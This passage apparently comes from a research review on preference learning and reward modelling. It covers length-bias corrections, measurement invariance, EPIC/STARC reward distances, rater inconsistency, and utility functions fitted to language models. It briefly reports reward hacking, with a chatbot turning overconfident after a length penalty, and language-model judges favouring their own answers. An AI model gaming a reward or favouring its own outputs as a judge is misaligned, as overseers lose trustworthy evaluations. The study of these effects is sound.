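Equal distributions are necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Suppose two replies score 1 and 2 in their short versions and 2 and 1 in their long versions. The short and long groups each contain a 1 and a 2, so a penalty on differences between their distributions would be zero, even though length changed both replies' scores.

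The penalty can also erase a real preference. Suppose detailed replies are worth 2 and thin ones 0, whatever their length, and that 80% of long replies but only 20% of short ones are detailed. Long replies are then worth 1.6 on average and short ones 0.4. The two distributions can match only if their averages are equal, and the simplest way to equalise them is to subtract 1.2 from the value of every long reply.

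| Reply | True value | Score after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Short and thin | 0 | 0 |
| Short and detailed | 2 | 2 |
| Long and thin | 0 | −1.2 |
| Long and detailed | 2 | 0.8 |

A long, detailed reply's lead over a short, thin one falls from 2 to 0.8. If every long reply were detailed and every short one thin, the correction would be 2 and the preference for detail would disappear. In practice, the Bradley–Terry part of the objective counteracts this, so how much of that preference is lost depends on λ.

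Treating tiredness as a nuisance would cause a similar error in the free-evening example. A learner that had to give the run one score for all evenings might choose 3, halfway between its true values of 5 when the person is rested and 1 when they are tired. It would then recommend the film, which is worth 4, even when the person was rested.

One way to limit the damage is to compare replies that are otherwise similar. The 2025 team also tried applying the penalty separately to chosen and rejected replies. If people mostly choose detailed replies, this mainly compares long detailed replies with short detailed ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026), which cites a finding that corrections for length often go too far, likewise aims for length to make no difference between equally correct answers, rather than for scores that are unrelated to length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for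 Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports a model whose average score hardly varied with length among the preferred answers to mathematics problems. That is reassuring for mathematics, where padding adds nothing, but it would be less reassuring for travel advice, where a longer answer may be more useful.

Another option is to add counterfactual examples that the training data lacks. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes a method that generates pairs of answers differing mainly in one quality that should matter, and labels the better one. It also takes two answers to one question, attaches them to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If only one of the tied answers has bullet points, a model that rewards bullet points for their own sake will wrongly prefer it, and training on these ties discourages that.

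Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, apply the idea to predicting which political statements someone will agree with. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and the usual way to compare two texts is the cosine similarity of their lists. Texts on the same topic in similar words get a high similarity, even if they take opposite sides. One example is a statement that something should be legal because religion has no place in politics. A standard model gave it a similarity of 0.87 to a version that changed "legal" to "illegal" and "no place" to "a place", but only 0.82 to a statement of the same view in different words.

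They split the model's numbers into a part that reflects a person's views and a part that reflects wording and style. If someone wrote statement a and prefers statement p to statement n, the learner is right when a is more similar to p than to n. That difference in similarity is

Δ_views + λ Δ_wording

with λ = 1 for ordinary cosine similarity. People who share a view often share a vocabulary, so the two terms usually agree and ordinary data can't show which one is doing the work. The researchers had language models write triplets in which they conflict, so that p has the same view as a in different words and n has nearly the same words but the opposite view. They proved that if the wording term favours the wrong statement on average, whatever the views term is, then any λ from 0 up to but not including 1 gives a lower Bradley–Terry loss than λ = 1.

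After training on synthetic triplets, an embedding model was tested on 11 sets of real opinions and votes from 1,462 people. Its accuracy on triplets made by rewriting these people's own statements rose from 48.3% to 80.0%. On their actual preferences, accuracy rose from 65.2% to 68.6% on average, but fell from 69.2% to 61.9% for a discussion of universal basic income and from 69.7% to 65.9% for a survey on personalised chatbots. Perhaps wording carried useful information about people's views on those subjects.

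Their proof also shows that the loss is still falling when λ reaches zero, so the best λ for this training data is negative, which means favouring statements because their wording is different. The researchers stopped training early to avoid this. If a nuisance always points to the wrong answer in the training examples, the learner learns to go against it, and so still depends on it.

When people's votes on the same topic were available, a simpler method worked better. Blair and colleagues left the embedding model unchanged and learned which 20 combinations of its numbers best predicted the votes. This method reached 77.6% on real preferences and 81.1% on the rewritten triplets, without training on any rewritten triplets. The embeddings evidently already contained the relevant information. About 50 labelled comparisons on a topic were enough to match the general-purpose version.

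Removing one nuisance can also make a system exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small chatbot with a penalty for long replies. Its replies became shorter but also overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell. Neither its confidence nor its accuracy changed when they trained it without the penalty. Someone who checked only the length of the replies would have judged the penalty a success.

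### Inferring errors along with utilities

Instead of removing errors from the data, a learner can estimate how a person makes them. De Peuter and colleagues do this with their model of people who have stable utilities but are unsure how good each option is. A person gets a noisy impression of each option's utility and a noisy impression of how the options compare on each attribute, such as which hotel is cheaper. The person combines these impressions and picks the option with the highest expected utility. The learner sees only the options and the choice, and infers the weights w in the utility function together with the settings θ for the person's errors:

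p(w, θ | choices) ∝ p(w) p(θ) × the product of p(choice | options, w, θ) over all choices

The settings θ include how noisy the impressions of utility are and the chance of misjudging a comparison. Calculating the last term exactly is impractical, so the researchers trained two neural networks on simulated choices to approximate it. One estimates the expected utilities a person would arrive at from their impressions, and the other estimates the chance of each choice.

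In their most relevant experiment, the researchers tested whether utilities learned from one kind of question would fit answers to another. They used an existing dataset in which people had chosen the more compact district from pairs of voting districts, and small groups of participants had ranked larger sets. They learned utilities from the pairwise choices and compared the rankings these implied with the rankings people gave. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the new model scored 0.62 and the Bradley–Terry model 0.16. This means the new model put about 81% of pairs in the same order as people did, compared with about 58% for the Bradley–Terry model.

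A variant that also let the weights depend on the options shown predicted the pairwise choices better but matched the rankings slightly less well, at 0.53. That difference could be chance, since there were only six sets to rank, but the model that best predicts answers to one question may not give the best account of what people think. The match between utilities and rankings also depended on assumptions about which errors were plausible. Compactness is also a convenient subject, because people are judging shapes rather than saying what they want.

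The approach works only as well as its model of error. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, by Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, extends the approach to cover false beliefs and biases. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choices alone can't show whether the assumed errors are the real ones.

### Changing the questions to suit the learner

Designers can also change how people answer instead of changing the learner. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied comparisons between short stretches of a driving game. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. In one stretch it might collect several coins, while in another it heads straight for the goal without reaching it. People who judge a stretch by its partial return, the points earned within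 it, will prefer the first, while people who judge it by its regret, how far it falls short of the best possible play, will prefer the second. If the learner treats answers as based on partial return when they are based on regret, it may learn that coins matter more than the goal.

The researchers taught every participant how the game's points worked, then tried three ways of encouraging them to base their answers on either points or regret. They displayed the relevant totals, trained people to calculate them, or reworded the question. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to count points, they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, and to encourage people to think about regret, they asked which reflected better decision-making.

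| Change | Target | People per group | Did answers move towards the target? | Did the learner do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying totals | Partial return | 39–42 | Yes | Yes |
| Displaying totals | Regret | 42–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Partial return | 10 | Yes | Yes |
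| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 | No | Yes |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 | Too little to rule out chance | Yes |

Showing the totals is impractical outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the reward function the learner is trying to find. The other groups were small, and rewording the question had weak and sometimes unintended effects. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to make people think about expected outcomes moved their answers significantly towards regret instead.

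One could object that this shapes people's preferences instead of revealing them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they changed only how people expressed a preference. That is true in their experiments by design, because the points were fixed, participants had learned them, and the learner's task was to recover them. But no one has taught the person with the free evening how many points a run is worth. Asking that person about tomorrow and asking about enjoyment could each produce consistent answers, but different ones. If the designers choose one question because it suits their algorithm, they are in effect choosing the person's criterion for the same reason.

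The objection has less force when the question was already unclear. Raters who have to guess what "helpful" means are already using some criterion, and telling them which one to use at least makes it known. But fitting the learner to people may be easier than training people to fit the learner. In the second game, untrained people's answers fit the regret standard better than the answers of people trained to count points fit the point-counting standard. The researchers also suggest asking several questions and keeping the answers separate. Counting points shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while regret shows that buying the ticket was a mistake, and a learner could use both facts.

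### Which designs could handle an unrecorded mood?

Suppose the person answers questions on many evenings and nobody records how tired they are. The kitchen robot's method won't help, because it needs the state to include the relevant context, as it did with the stove's heat. A context-aware reward model has no information about tiredness unless the person mentions it. The learner also can't calculate a penalty for depending on mood, because it can't sort the answers by mood.

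Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that, under their assumptions, a learner can identify the factors that reflect intended preferences even when it has no stand-in for the nuisances. But those factors are properties of the data, such as the text of the replies. The result may not extend to tiredness, which is a property of the person and can change their verdict on the same two replies from one evening to the next.

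Inferring the mood is more promising. Suppose the learner knows the person's utilities when rested and when tired, and thinks the two states are equally likely. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person picks the film over the run 27% of the time when rested and 95% of the time when tired. Seeing them pick the film raises the probability that they are tired from 50% to 78%. If they also pick the film over a swim that is just as enjoyable and tiring as the run, the probability rises to 93%.

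This calculation needs several answers from the same evening and a record of which answers belong together. It also needs a good account of how tiredness affects the answers, which the learner would have to build without knowing when the person was tired. With only one answer per evening, distributional preference learning might show that the value of a run varies a lot, but not on which evenings it is low.

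A much simpler approach would be for the assistant to ask how tired the person is before asking what they would like to do. Methods that need a recorded context could then use the answer. This adds just one question an evening, but it covers only the moods that the designers thought to ask about.

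## How can invariance be tested?

Suppose a person makes 100 comparisons one evening when rested, repeats them another evening when tired, and answers 16 of them differently. Tiredness may not have caused any of the differences, because people also contradict themselves when nothing has changed.

### A baseline for disagreement

If each answer departs from the person's usual one with probability τ, two answers to the same comparison differ when exactly one of them departs. The chance of this is

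disagreement = 2τ(1 − τ)

When τ is 5%, repeated answers differ 9.5% of the time. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, used this formula to estimate how often survey answers are wrong. They reran eight political science studies in which people choose between two options, such as candidates or housing developments, each described by a list of attributes. After five choices, each person saw the first pair again with the sides swapped. People picked the same option between 73% and 81% of the time, and none of the 9,472 respondents in the wider project reported noticing a repeat. If repeated answers agree 75% of the time, τ is about 15%.

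A researcher needs repeats in both contexts, because repeats on rested evenings alone don't give a fair baseline. Suppose tiredness only makes the person careless, raising τ from 5% to 12%. Answers from a rested and a tired evening will then differ 15.8% of the time, although no preference has changed. Answers from two rested evenings will differ 9.5% of the time, and answers from two tired evenings 21.1%. The average of these two rates is 15.3%, which accounts for nearly all of the 15.8%. In general, if someone picks the run over the film with probability p in one context and q in the other, disagreement between the contexts exceeds the average disagreement within them by (p − q)².

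Noise also makes real reversals harder to detect. If a share r of preferences reverse and τ is the same in both contexts, disagreement rises by r(1 − 2τ)². When 8% of preferences reverse, a baseline of 9.5% rises to 16%, but a baseline of 25% rises only to 29%.

To tell 10% from 16% with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the usual formula gives

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84) / 0.06² ≈ 490

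The test requires 490 independent repeats in each condition, such as one from each of 490 people. Fifty repeats from one careless person are weak evidence about anyone else. Distinguishing 25% from 29% requires over 1,900 repeats in each condition.

Researchers should also assign moods at random where they can, as the studies with film clips did. People who happen to be tired may differ from rested people in age, work and other ways. Testing the same person in both moods removes these differences, but the order of the sessions should be random, because people get bored or change their minds over time.

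When different people answer in each context, the baseline is how well two groups agree within one context. *LLMAdBench* (2026) had people compare chatbot replies containing advertising, either with or without a label. It repeatedly split the answers in each condition into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it, so noise could explain little of any large difference between the conditions. This check applies only to group averages, which can stay the same even when individuals change their answers.

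### From repeats to new contexts

Repeating the same question is the weakest test, because people and learners can pass it without having a stable preference. The tests below are listed from easiest to hardest.

| Test | What changes | Who could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Only the time | Someone who always picks the option on the left |
| Rewording | The wording of the question | The same person |
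| Order swap | The positions of the options | Someone who always picks the longer reply |
| Changed criterion | The aim of the comparison | A learner with a separate list of answers for each criterion |
| Prediction in a new context | The context the learner trained on | A learner that ignores context, if this context happens not to matter |

People often answer close comparisons differently when asked the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same chatbot replies again after three days. Their "slightly better" answers were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on pairs with a "much better" reply. This makes the test less noisy but leaves out the comparisons that a change of context is most likely to reverse. Ratings can look steadier than choices. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026),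 people rated how similar two replies were, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point out of five. With ratings of quality, a one-point move could reverse a close preference.

When a question is repeated with its options swapped, a changed answer could come from noise or from the new order, so a full test needs repeats with and without the swap. Clayton and colleagues compared the two kinds of repeat in three further surveys and found little difference.

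When the criterion changes, the answer can change too, as long as the representation predicts the change. Under the weighted sum of enjoyment and lasting benefit, for example, the run should overtake the call as the question puts more weight on tomorrow, and then stay ahead. If the run fell behind again, that would count against the weighted sum.

The hardest test is to train a learner on answers from one context and have it predict answers in another. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five versions of a task in which they judged whether tweets from the same set of 3,000 contained hate speech or offensive language. One version put both questions on one screen. Others separated them or had people answer one question about a whole batch before starting on the other. Across the versions, the share of "offensive" labels ranged from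 51.6% to 59.0%, and the share of "hate speech" labels from 26.8% to 33.5%.

The researchers trained a separate small language model on each version's labels and tested each model on all five. Models did no better on labels from their own version than on labels from the others, so what they had learned carried over. But one of the two accuracy measures depends only on how a model orders the tweets, so it would not detect a version that simply made people more willing to call any tweet offensive. A new form layout is also a much smaller change than going from rested to exhausted.

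A learner can pass many of these tests by ignoring things that matter. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), researchers altered the input to a reward model that ranked answers to mathematics problems, and the ranking changed least when they removed the problem. Whether an answer is right depends on the problem, so this stability is a fault. A good test therefore also includes some changes that should alter the ranking.

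### The same values under different names

Liang, Glover and Hawkins (2026), in *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking*, combined repeats, rewording and a change of method in one design. People put ten values in order of importance, then did so again minutes later. Some ranked the whole list by dragging values into place. Others used best–worst scaling, in which a person sees a few options at a time and picks only the most and least important. The survey had 11 sets of five or six values, and each value's score was

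(times picked as most important − times picked as least important) / times shown

For some people, the names changed between the two tasks. For example, "benevolence" might become "helpful, honest, forgiving". The table gives the average agreement between a person's two orderings, where 1 means identical, 0 unrelated and −1 reversed.

| Methods used | Same names | Names changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking twice | 0.55 | 0.31 |
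| Best–worst scaling twice | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| One of each | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The column for the same names is the baseline. Switching methods gave an agreement of 0.75, which is between the levels of agreement each method had with itself, so there is no sign that the method changed people's orderings. Changing the names lowered agreement sharply in every row. People may have had good reason to answer differently, since someone can care about "security" without caring much about "clean, national security, social order".

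Best–worst scaling was more reliable overall than ranking, at 0.69 against 0.47. But its sessions also took longer, averaging 8.6 minutes instead of 4.6, and collected 22 choices per task, and longer surveys tend to be more reliable whatever the method. The greater reliability made the effect of the names easier to see but didn't make people's answers less sensitive to them. Rankings were least stable in the middle, where 81% of sixth places changed, compared with 54% of first places.

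### Measuring the same thing

A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will prefer the reply that explains the law to the tenant, whether asked today or next week and whichever position the reply appears in. The rater passes every repeat test while answering a different question from the one the researchers meant to ask. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks can't detect this, because the rater's preferences are real and stable.

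Psychologists look for such problems by testing measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems tests designed for humans, quotes Meredith's formal definition from 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the answer, ξ is the quality the question is meant to measure, g is the group or occasion, and F is the distribution of answers. If we know how helpful a reply is, also knowing who rated it or when should not help us predict its rating.

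The usual test assumes that each answer follows a straight line plus noise:

x = ν + λξ + noise

The loading λ is how much the answer rises when the quality rises by one unit, and the intercept ν is the expected answer when the quality is zero. Invariance has three levels, which *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* applies to surveys of human values.

| Level | What must be the same | What researchers can then compare |
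|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which questions measure which quality | No scores yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Differences between scores |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Average scores |

Suppose a rested rater gives a reply with helpfulness ξ a score of 1 + 0.8ξ, so replies with a helpfulness of 5 and 7.5 get 5 and 7. If tiredness lowers the intercept by 1, the replies get 4 and 6. If tiredness instead halves the loading to 0.4, they get 3 and 4. Neither change reverses the order of two replies rated on the same evening, so a learner that uses only comparisons within an evening needs less invariance than one that pools ratings from different evenings.

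Researchers first fit the model to each group separately, then force the loadings and intercepts to be equal across groups and check whether the fit gets significantly worse. This normally takes several questions about the same quality. If raters also say whether each reply gives relevant facts and whether it solves the user's problem, those who read "helpful" as "informative" will stand out, because their helpfulness ratings will match their ratings for relevant facts more closely than other people's do. The method won't detect a group that misreads all the questions in the same way.

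*Refining Effect-Size Measures and Classification for Differential Item Functioning* (2026) warns that different methods can disagree about whether a question works differently between groups. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) offers a method for datasets with only one question per criterion, which are common, but recommends using several questions where possible. All of these methods compare groups, so with a single rater it may be simpler to ask that person what they take "helpful" to mean.

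### Distances between reward functions

If a learner has fitted a separate reward function to each context, we can compare the functions themselves. Subtracting one from the other won't do, because rescaling a function or adding a constant doesn't change the preference. EPIC, a measure that Gleave and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), uses the correlation ρ between the two functions' values:

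distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for functions that differ only in scale and shift, and 1 for exact opposites. This formula is enough for a single choice, such as how to spend a free evening. The table compares other sets of utilities with the rested person's (C 6, R 5, F 4).

| Utilities | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled: C 12, R 10, F 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Same ordering, but a much worse film: C 6, R 5, F 1 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
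| Tired: C 5, R 1, F 4 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| Tomorrow: C 5, R 12, F 2 | 0.29 | 0.59 |

A test of orderings alone would miss the change in the second row. The distances also depend on which options we include.

Tasks with many steps raise another problem. A robot might gain points whenever it moves closer to its goal and lose them whenever it moves away. These points can speed up learning, but they don't change which route is best. EPIC removes such bonuses, called potential shaping, before it calculates the correlation. It replaces the reward R for moving from state s to state s′ by action a with

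R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

The capital letters inside the brackets are randomly drawn states and actions, E is the average over these draws, and γ is the discount on later rewards. Any shaping in the first term cancels with the shaping in the other terms.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance sets an upper limit on how much a robot can lose by acting on the wrong reward function. In their experiments, it also predicted how well robots trained on learned rewards would do in new environments. But EPIC's random draws can include moves that never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC therefore relies on learned rewards in situations unlike the training data, where those rewards may be inaccurate.

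*STARC* (2023) proved that no measure of EPIC's kind is sound, meaning that a small distance doesn't guarantee a small loss relative to what is at stake. Suppose two reward functions disagree about everything a robot can do but give the same enormous rewards for walking through walls. The impossible moves dominate the correlation, so EPIC rates the functions as nearly identical. EPIC's guarantee still holds, but its limit on the loss grows with the size of the rewards and becomes too loose to be useful. STARC's own measures avoid this problem by accounting for how the environment works.

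A researcher could test invariance by fitting one function to rested answers and another to tired ones, then comparing the distance between them with the distance between functions fitted to two halves of the rested answers. A large distance wouldn't rule out a shared representation. The kitchen robot's reward functions for a hot and a cold stove should differ even though its owner's weights stay the same, so in that case the researcher would have to compare the weights or check predictions at an intermediate heat.

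### Sorting raters' inconsistencies

Ghafouri and colleagues tried several of these tests on existing data. They compared the scores that the same person gave to similar prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Inconsistent pairs made up 19.9% of near-identical pairs in PRISM (136 of 683) and 35.7% of similar pairs in PluriHarms (240 of 673), where people rated how harmful prompts were.

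The PluriHarms figure overstates the problem. It covers only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them one prompt was more harmful than the other. Based on the breakdown in their appendix, the rater seems to have correctly scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher in 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases. The PRISM figure depends on which pairs count. A wider pool of pairs in the appendix gives about 55%, though it may include different replies to similar prompts, which people could reasonably score differently.

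The 44 PRISM cases in which someone scored the same reply inconsistently included non-attitudes, constructed preferences and two rarer types. The researchers suggested a different treatment for each of the four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A routine greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 | Discard or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question |
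| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

Three of the PluriHarms pairs made the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across all raters, the two versions averaged 79.6 and 64.7, which suggests that the wording mattered. In a pair about finding flaws in software, 22.2% of people gave the two versions very different scores, but the averages were close, at 48.2 and 49.3. Ordinary noise could produce that pattern, and it can't be ruled out because nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice.

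The finding that filtering out inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of majority harm labels rests on another measure of consistency. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, the researchers divided the variance of the rater's scores by the variance expected for a random selection of that rater's scores. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in severity, so a rater who distinguishes carefully between mild and serious privacy risks could look inconsistent. In simulations with five raters per prompt, keeping only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 labels, and keeping only the less consistent half flipped 11. It would help to know how many labels a random half would flip.

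Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that a better statistical model of noise could account for the inconsistencies. They reply that answers with no preference behind them need different treatment from answers that depend on wording. I find this convincing in principle, but acting on it requires a more reliable way to tell the two apart than sorting by content. They also doubt that inattention explains everything, since inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. They expect human judgments to remain important for safety and personalisation even if more training relies on tasks with checkable answers. They acknowledge that they don't know how common these problems are elsewhere, or whether filtering would produce better reward models.

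They respond to the objection about cost by arguing that a basic check is cheap, since repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 project would add $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, with 20 or more other items between an item and its repeat. That is enough to find raters who answer at random, but a rater who agrees with themselves on 18 of 20 repeats could plausibly have a true rate of 70% to 97%. More thorough checks add reworded questions. The most thorough also add retests after a week or two, tests of measurement invariance and interviews, which raise the cost by 50% or more.

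### Separating values from style

The last test measures which of two explanations a learner applies in a new context when its examples fit both equally well. Suppose someone keeps choosing doctors who explain treatments thoroughly, and all of them are family doctors. An assistant could learn that the person values thorough explanations or that they like family doctors. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a test of this kind for language models in *Deep Value Benchmark*.

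In each trial, a model read 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user choosing between two AI tools. The user always chose the tool with the same value and surface feature, such as one that prioritized avoiding harm and used formal language over one that prioritized justice and used informal language. The test question then swapped the surface features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose the tool that prioritized avoiding harm but used informal language, or the one that prioritized justice but used formal language. The trials covered 11 values and 20 pairs of surface features, in settings such as healthcare and finance.

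Across nine models, the predictions followed the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model did worse than guessing, and more examples made no difference. Larger models did slightly worse overall than smaller ones. The rate varied between values, reaching 51% for tradition. The models, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old.

The 30% measures which explanation the models defaulted to. It isn't an error rate, because the examples never showed which explanation was right, and a person reading them might also notice formal language first. When the researchers had people check the materials, 91% of predictions followed the value, but these people were told what the user valued and didn't have to do the hard part, working it out from the choices.

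A follow-up experiment is stronger evidence of a weakness. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models to follow the underlying value, the rate rose only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step, without that instruction, lowered it to 25%, apparently because they reasoned mainly about the surface features. The models could match options to values when told which values were involved, so the difficulty seems to be inferring the value from a series of choices. The researchers gave the models examples only in the prompt, with no further training. They also linked each value perfectly to one feature, which rarely happens in real data. A version in which a few examples broke that link would test whether the models can find the value when the evidence favours it.

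## Would using language models as judges remove the problem?

Developers increasingly ask a language model, instead of a person, which of two chatbot replies is better. A model doesn't get hungry, and it can answer the same question repeatedly without remembering its earlier answers. If its preferences also stayed the same when the question changed, it could give the consistent answers that people don't. Much of the evidence on this comes from researchers who ask models to choose between outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and check whether one utility function fits the answers.

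### Fitting a utility function to a model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". They usually repeated each prompt ten times, swapped the options, and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome. They then fitted a bell curve of possible utilities to each outcome, using the same formula as the mean-and-variance version of distributional preference learning.

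If a model chose at random within every pair, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. The fitted utilities also predicted new choices better in larger models. For GPT-4o and its smaller version, the utilities barely changed when the researchers translated the questions into other languages, added typing errors, reworded them or placed them after long software logs.

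The order of the options mattered when a model had no clear favourite. GPT-4o tended to pick A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow a model to state it. Averaging over both orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 split, and the utilities then fit the rest of the model's choices much better.

But a bias towards one position could produce the same pattern. Suppose a model's utility for one outcome is higher by 1, and its bias adds 3 to whichever outcome is in position A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, it picks the better outcome 98% of the time when that outcome is A and 12% of the time when it is B. The average is 55%, compared with 73% for a model without the bias. Averaging over the two orders therefore still identifies the preferred outcome, but it makes the model look closer to indifferent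 than it is.

### Taking away the forced choice

The most widely discussed result in *Utility Engineering* was that GPT-4o's choices implied trading roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the country comparisons. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" for every pair on a five-point scale that included one.

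The forced choices may still have been meaningful. A slight leaning would disappear from the answers once a neutral option was offered, and GPT-4o may have learned in training that neutrality is the acceptable answer to such questions. Mazeika and colleagues had warned that the model might deny these preferences if asked outright. But their robustness checks all used a forced choice, so they could not have shown how much the results depended on it.

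A neutral option can also make a model look more consistent. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, twice for each of 24 models, once from abstract comparisons of the values and once from the model's choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both tasks, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. Allowing neutral answers to the abstract questions raised this to about 0.7, apparently because it removed comparisons on which the model had no firm view. Allowing them in the dilemmas too brought the correlation close to zero or below it for many models. This is weak evidence of contradiction, because the researchers discarded neutral answers and some models gave few others.

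Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a model's preferences stay consistent as an outcome gradually improves. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models compare each version with the same 30 statements. A better version should win at least as often as a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, in only 59.5% of cases did the win rate rise or stay level through all seven versions. But when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

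The test behind the 59.5% is strict in that a single drop from 50% to 45% counts as a failure, and most of the curves were close to steadily rising. But it also passes an outcome that loses every comparison at all seven levels. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, 80.1%, but its average curve was also notably flat. Comparing models within one family is more informative. Letting GPT-5.4 reason before answering raised its score from 41.3% to 58.6%, but the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better both with and without reasoning, which counts against the claim that coherence simply grows with size.

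Like people, models respond to a change of criterion. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had eight models compare films. Among the larger models, rankings from similarly worded questions had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. When the researchers asked for recommendations to a general audience instead, the correlation with the original ranking fell to about 0.3. The two rankings can differ without being inconsistent, because a film one prefers may not be a good recommendation for strangers. A developer who asks a model for "the better film" therefore still has to specify who the film is for.

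### Ratings, choices and free answers

*STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of eliciting preferences from the same 35 model configurations. The tests used 5,144 situations, most of them moral or practical dilemmas. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between them in pairs, and wrote its own response without seeing the options. It also answered a standard values questionnaire. The researchers used each kind of answer to rank ten broad values, such as security and benevolence, and compared the rankings.

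| Rankings compared | Typical rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free answers | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and free answers | 0.04 |

In one situation, for example, the model GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but a different response won all eight of its paired comparisons. When GLM-4.7 wrote its own answer, it wrote about legal options and safety.

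The low figures for free answers are hard to interpret because another program labeled the values each text expressed. One program found no values in nearly half of the texts, while another found several in almost every text. No configuration met the researchers' standard for drawing conclusions from this part of the study. Measuring the link between ratings and choices doesn't require such a program. Among the 17 configurations with enough usable answers, the typical one chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Ten of the 17 passed all the researchers' checks.

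Two of the other results matter directly for judging. Option order affected the choices of all 18 configurations that could be tested for it, by up to 16 percentage points. All 17 configurations that qualified for a test of self-preference favoured their own earlier answers over the prepared ones. Those answers may simply have been better, since each model had written them for the situation, but the result is still a concern for developers who use a model to judge its own replies. STONIC covered only models with downloadable weights, a gap that a later benchmark, *GYROval* (2026), was designed to fill.

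A model's ranking of outcomes may also reveal little about how it behaves in other tasks. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to seven newer models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Work done after a plea for more effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models had room to improve. The choices were therefore a poor guide to behaviour in a different task, but this doesn't make them insincere, since a person might also write equally well for a favourite charity and a less favoured one.

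### Emotion attached to an option

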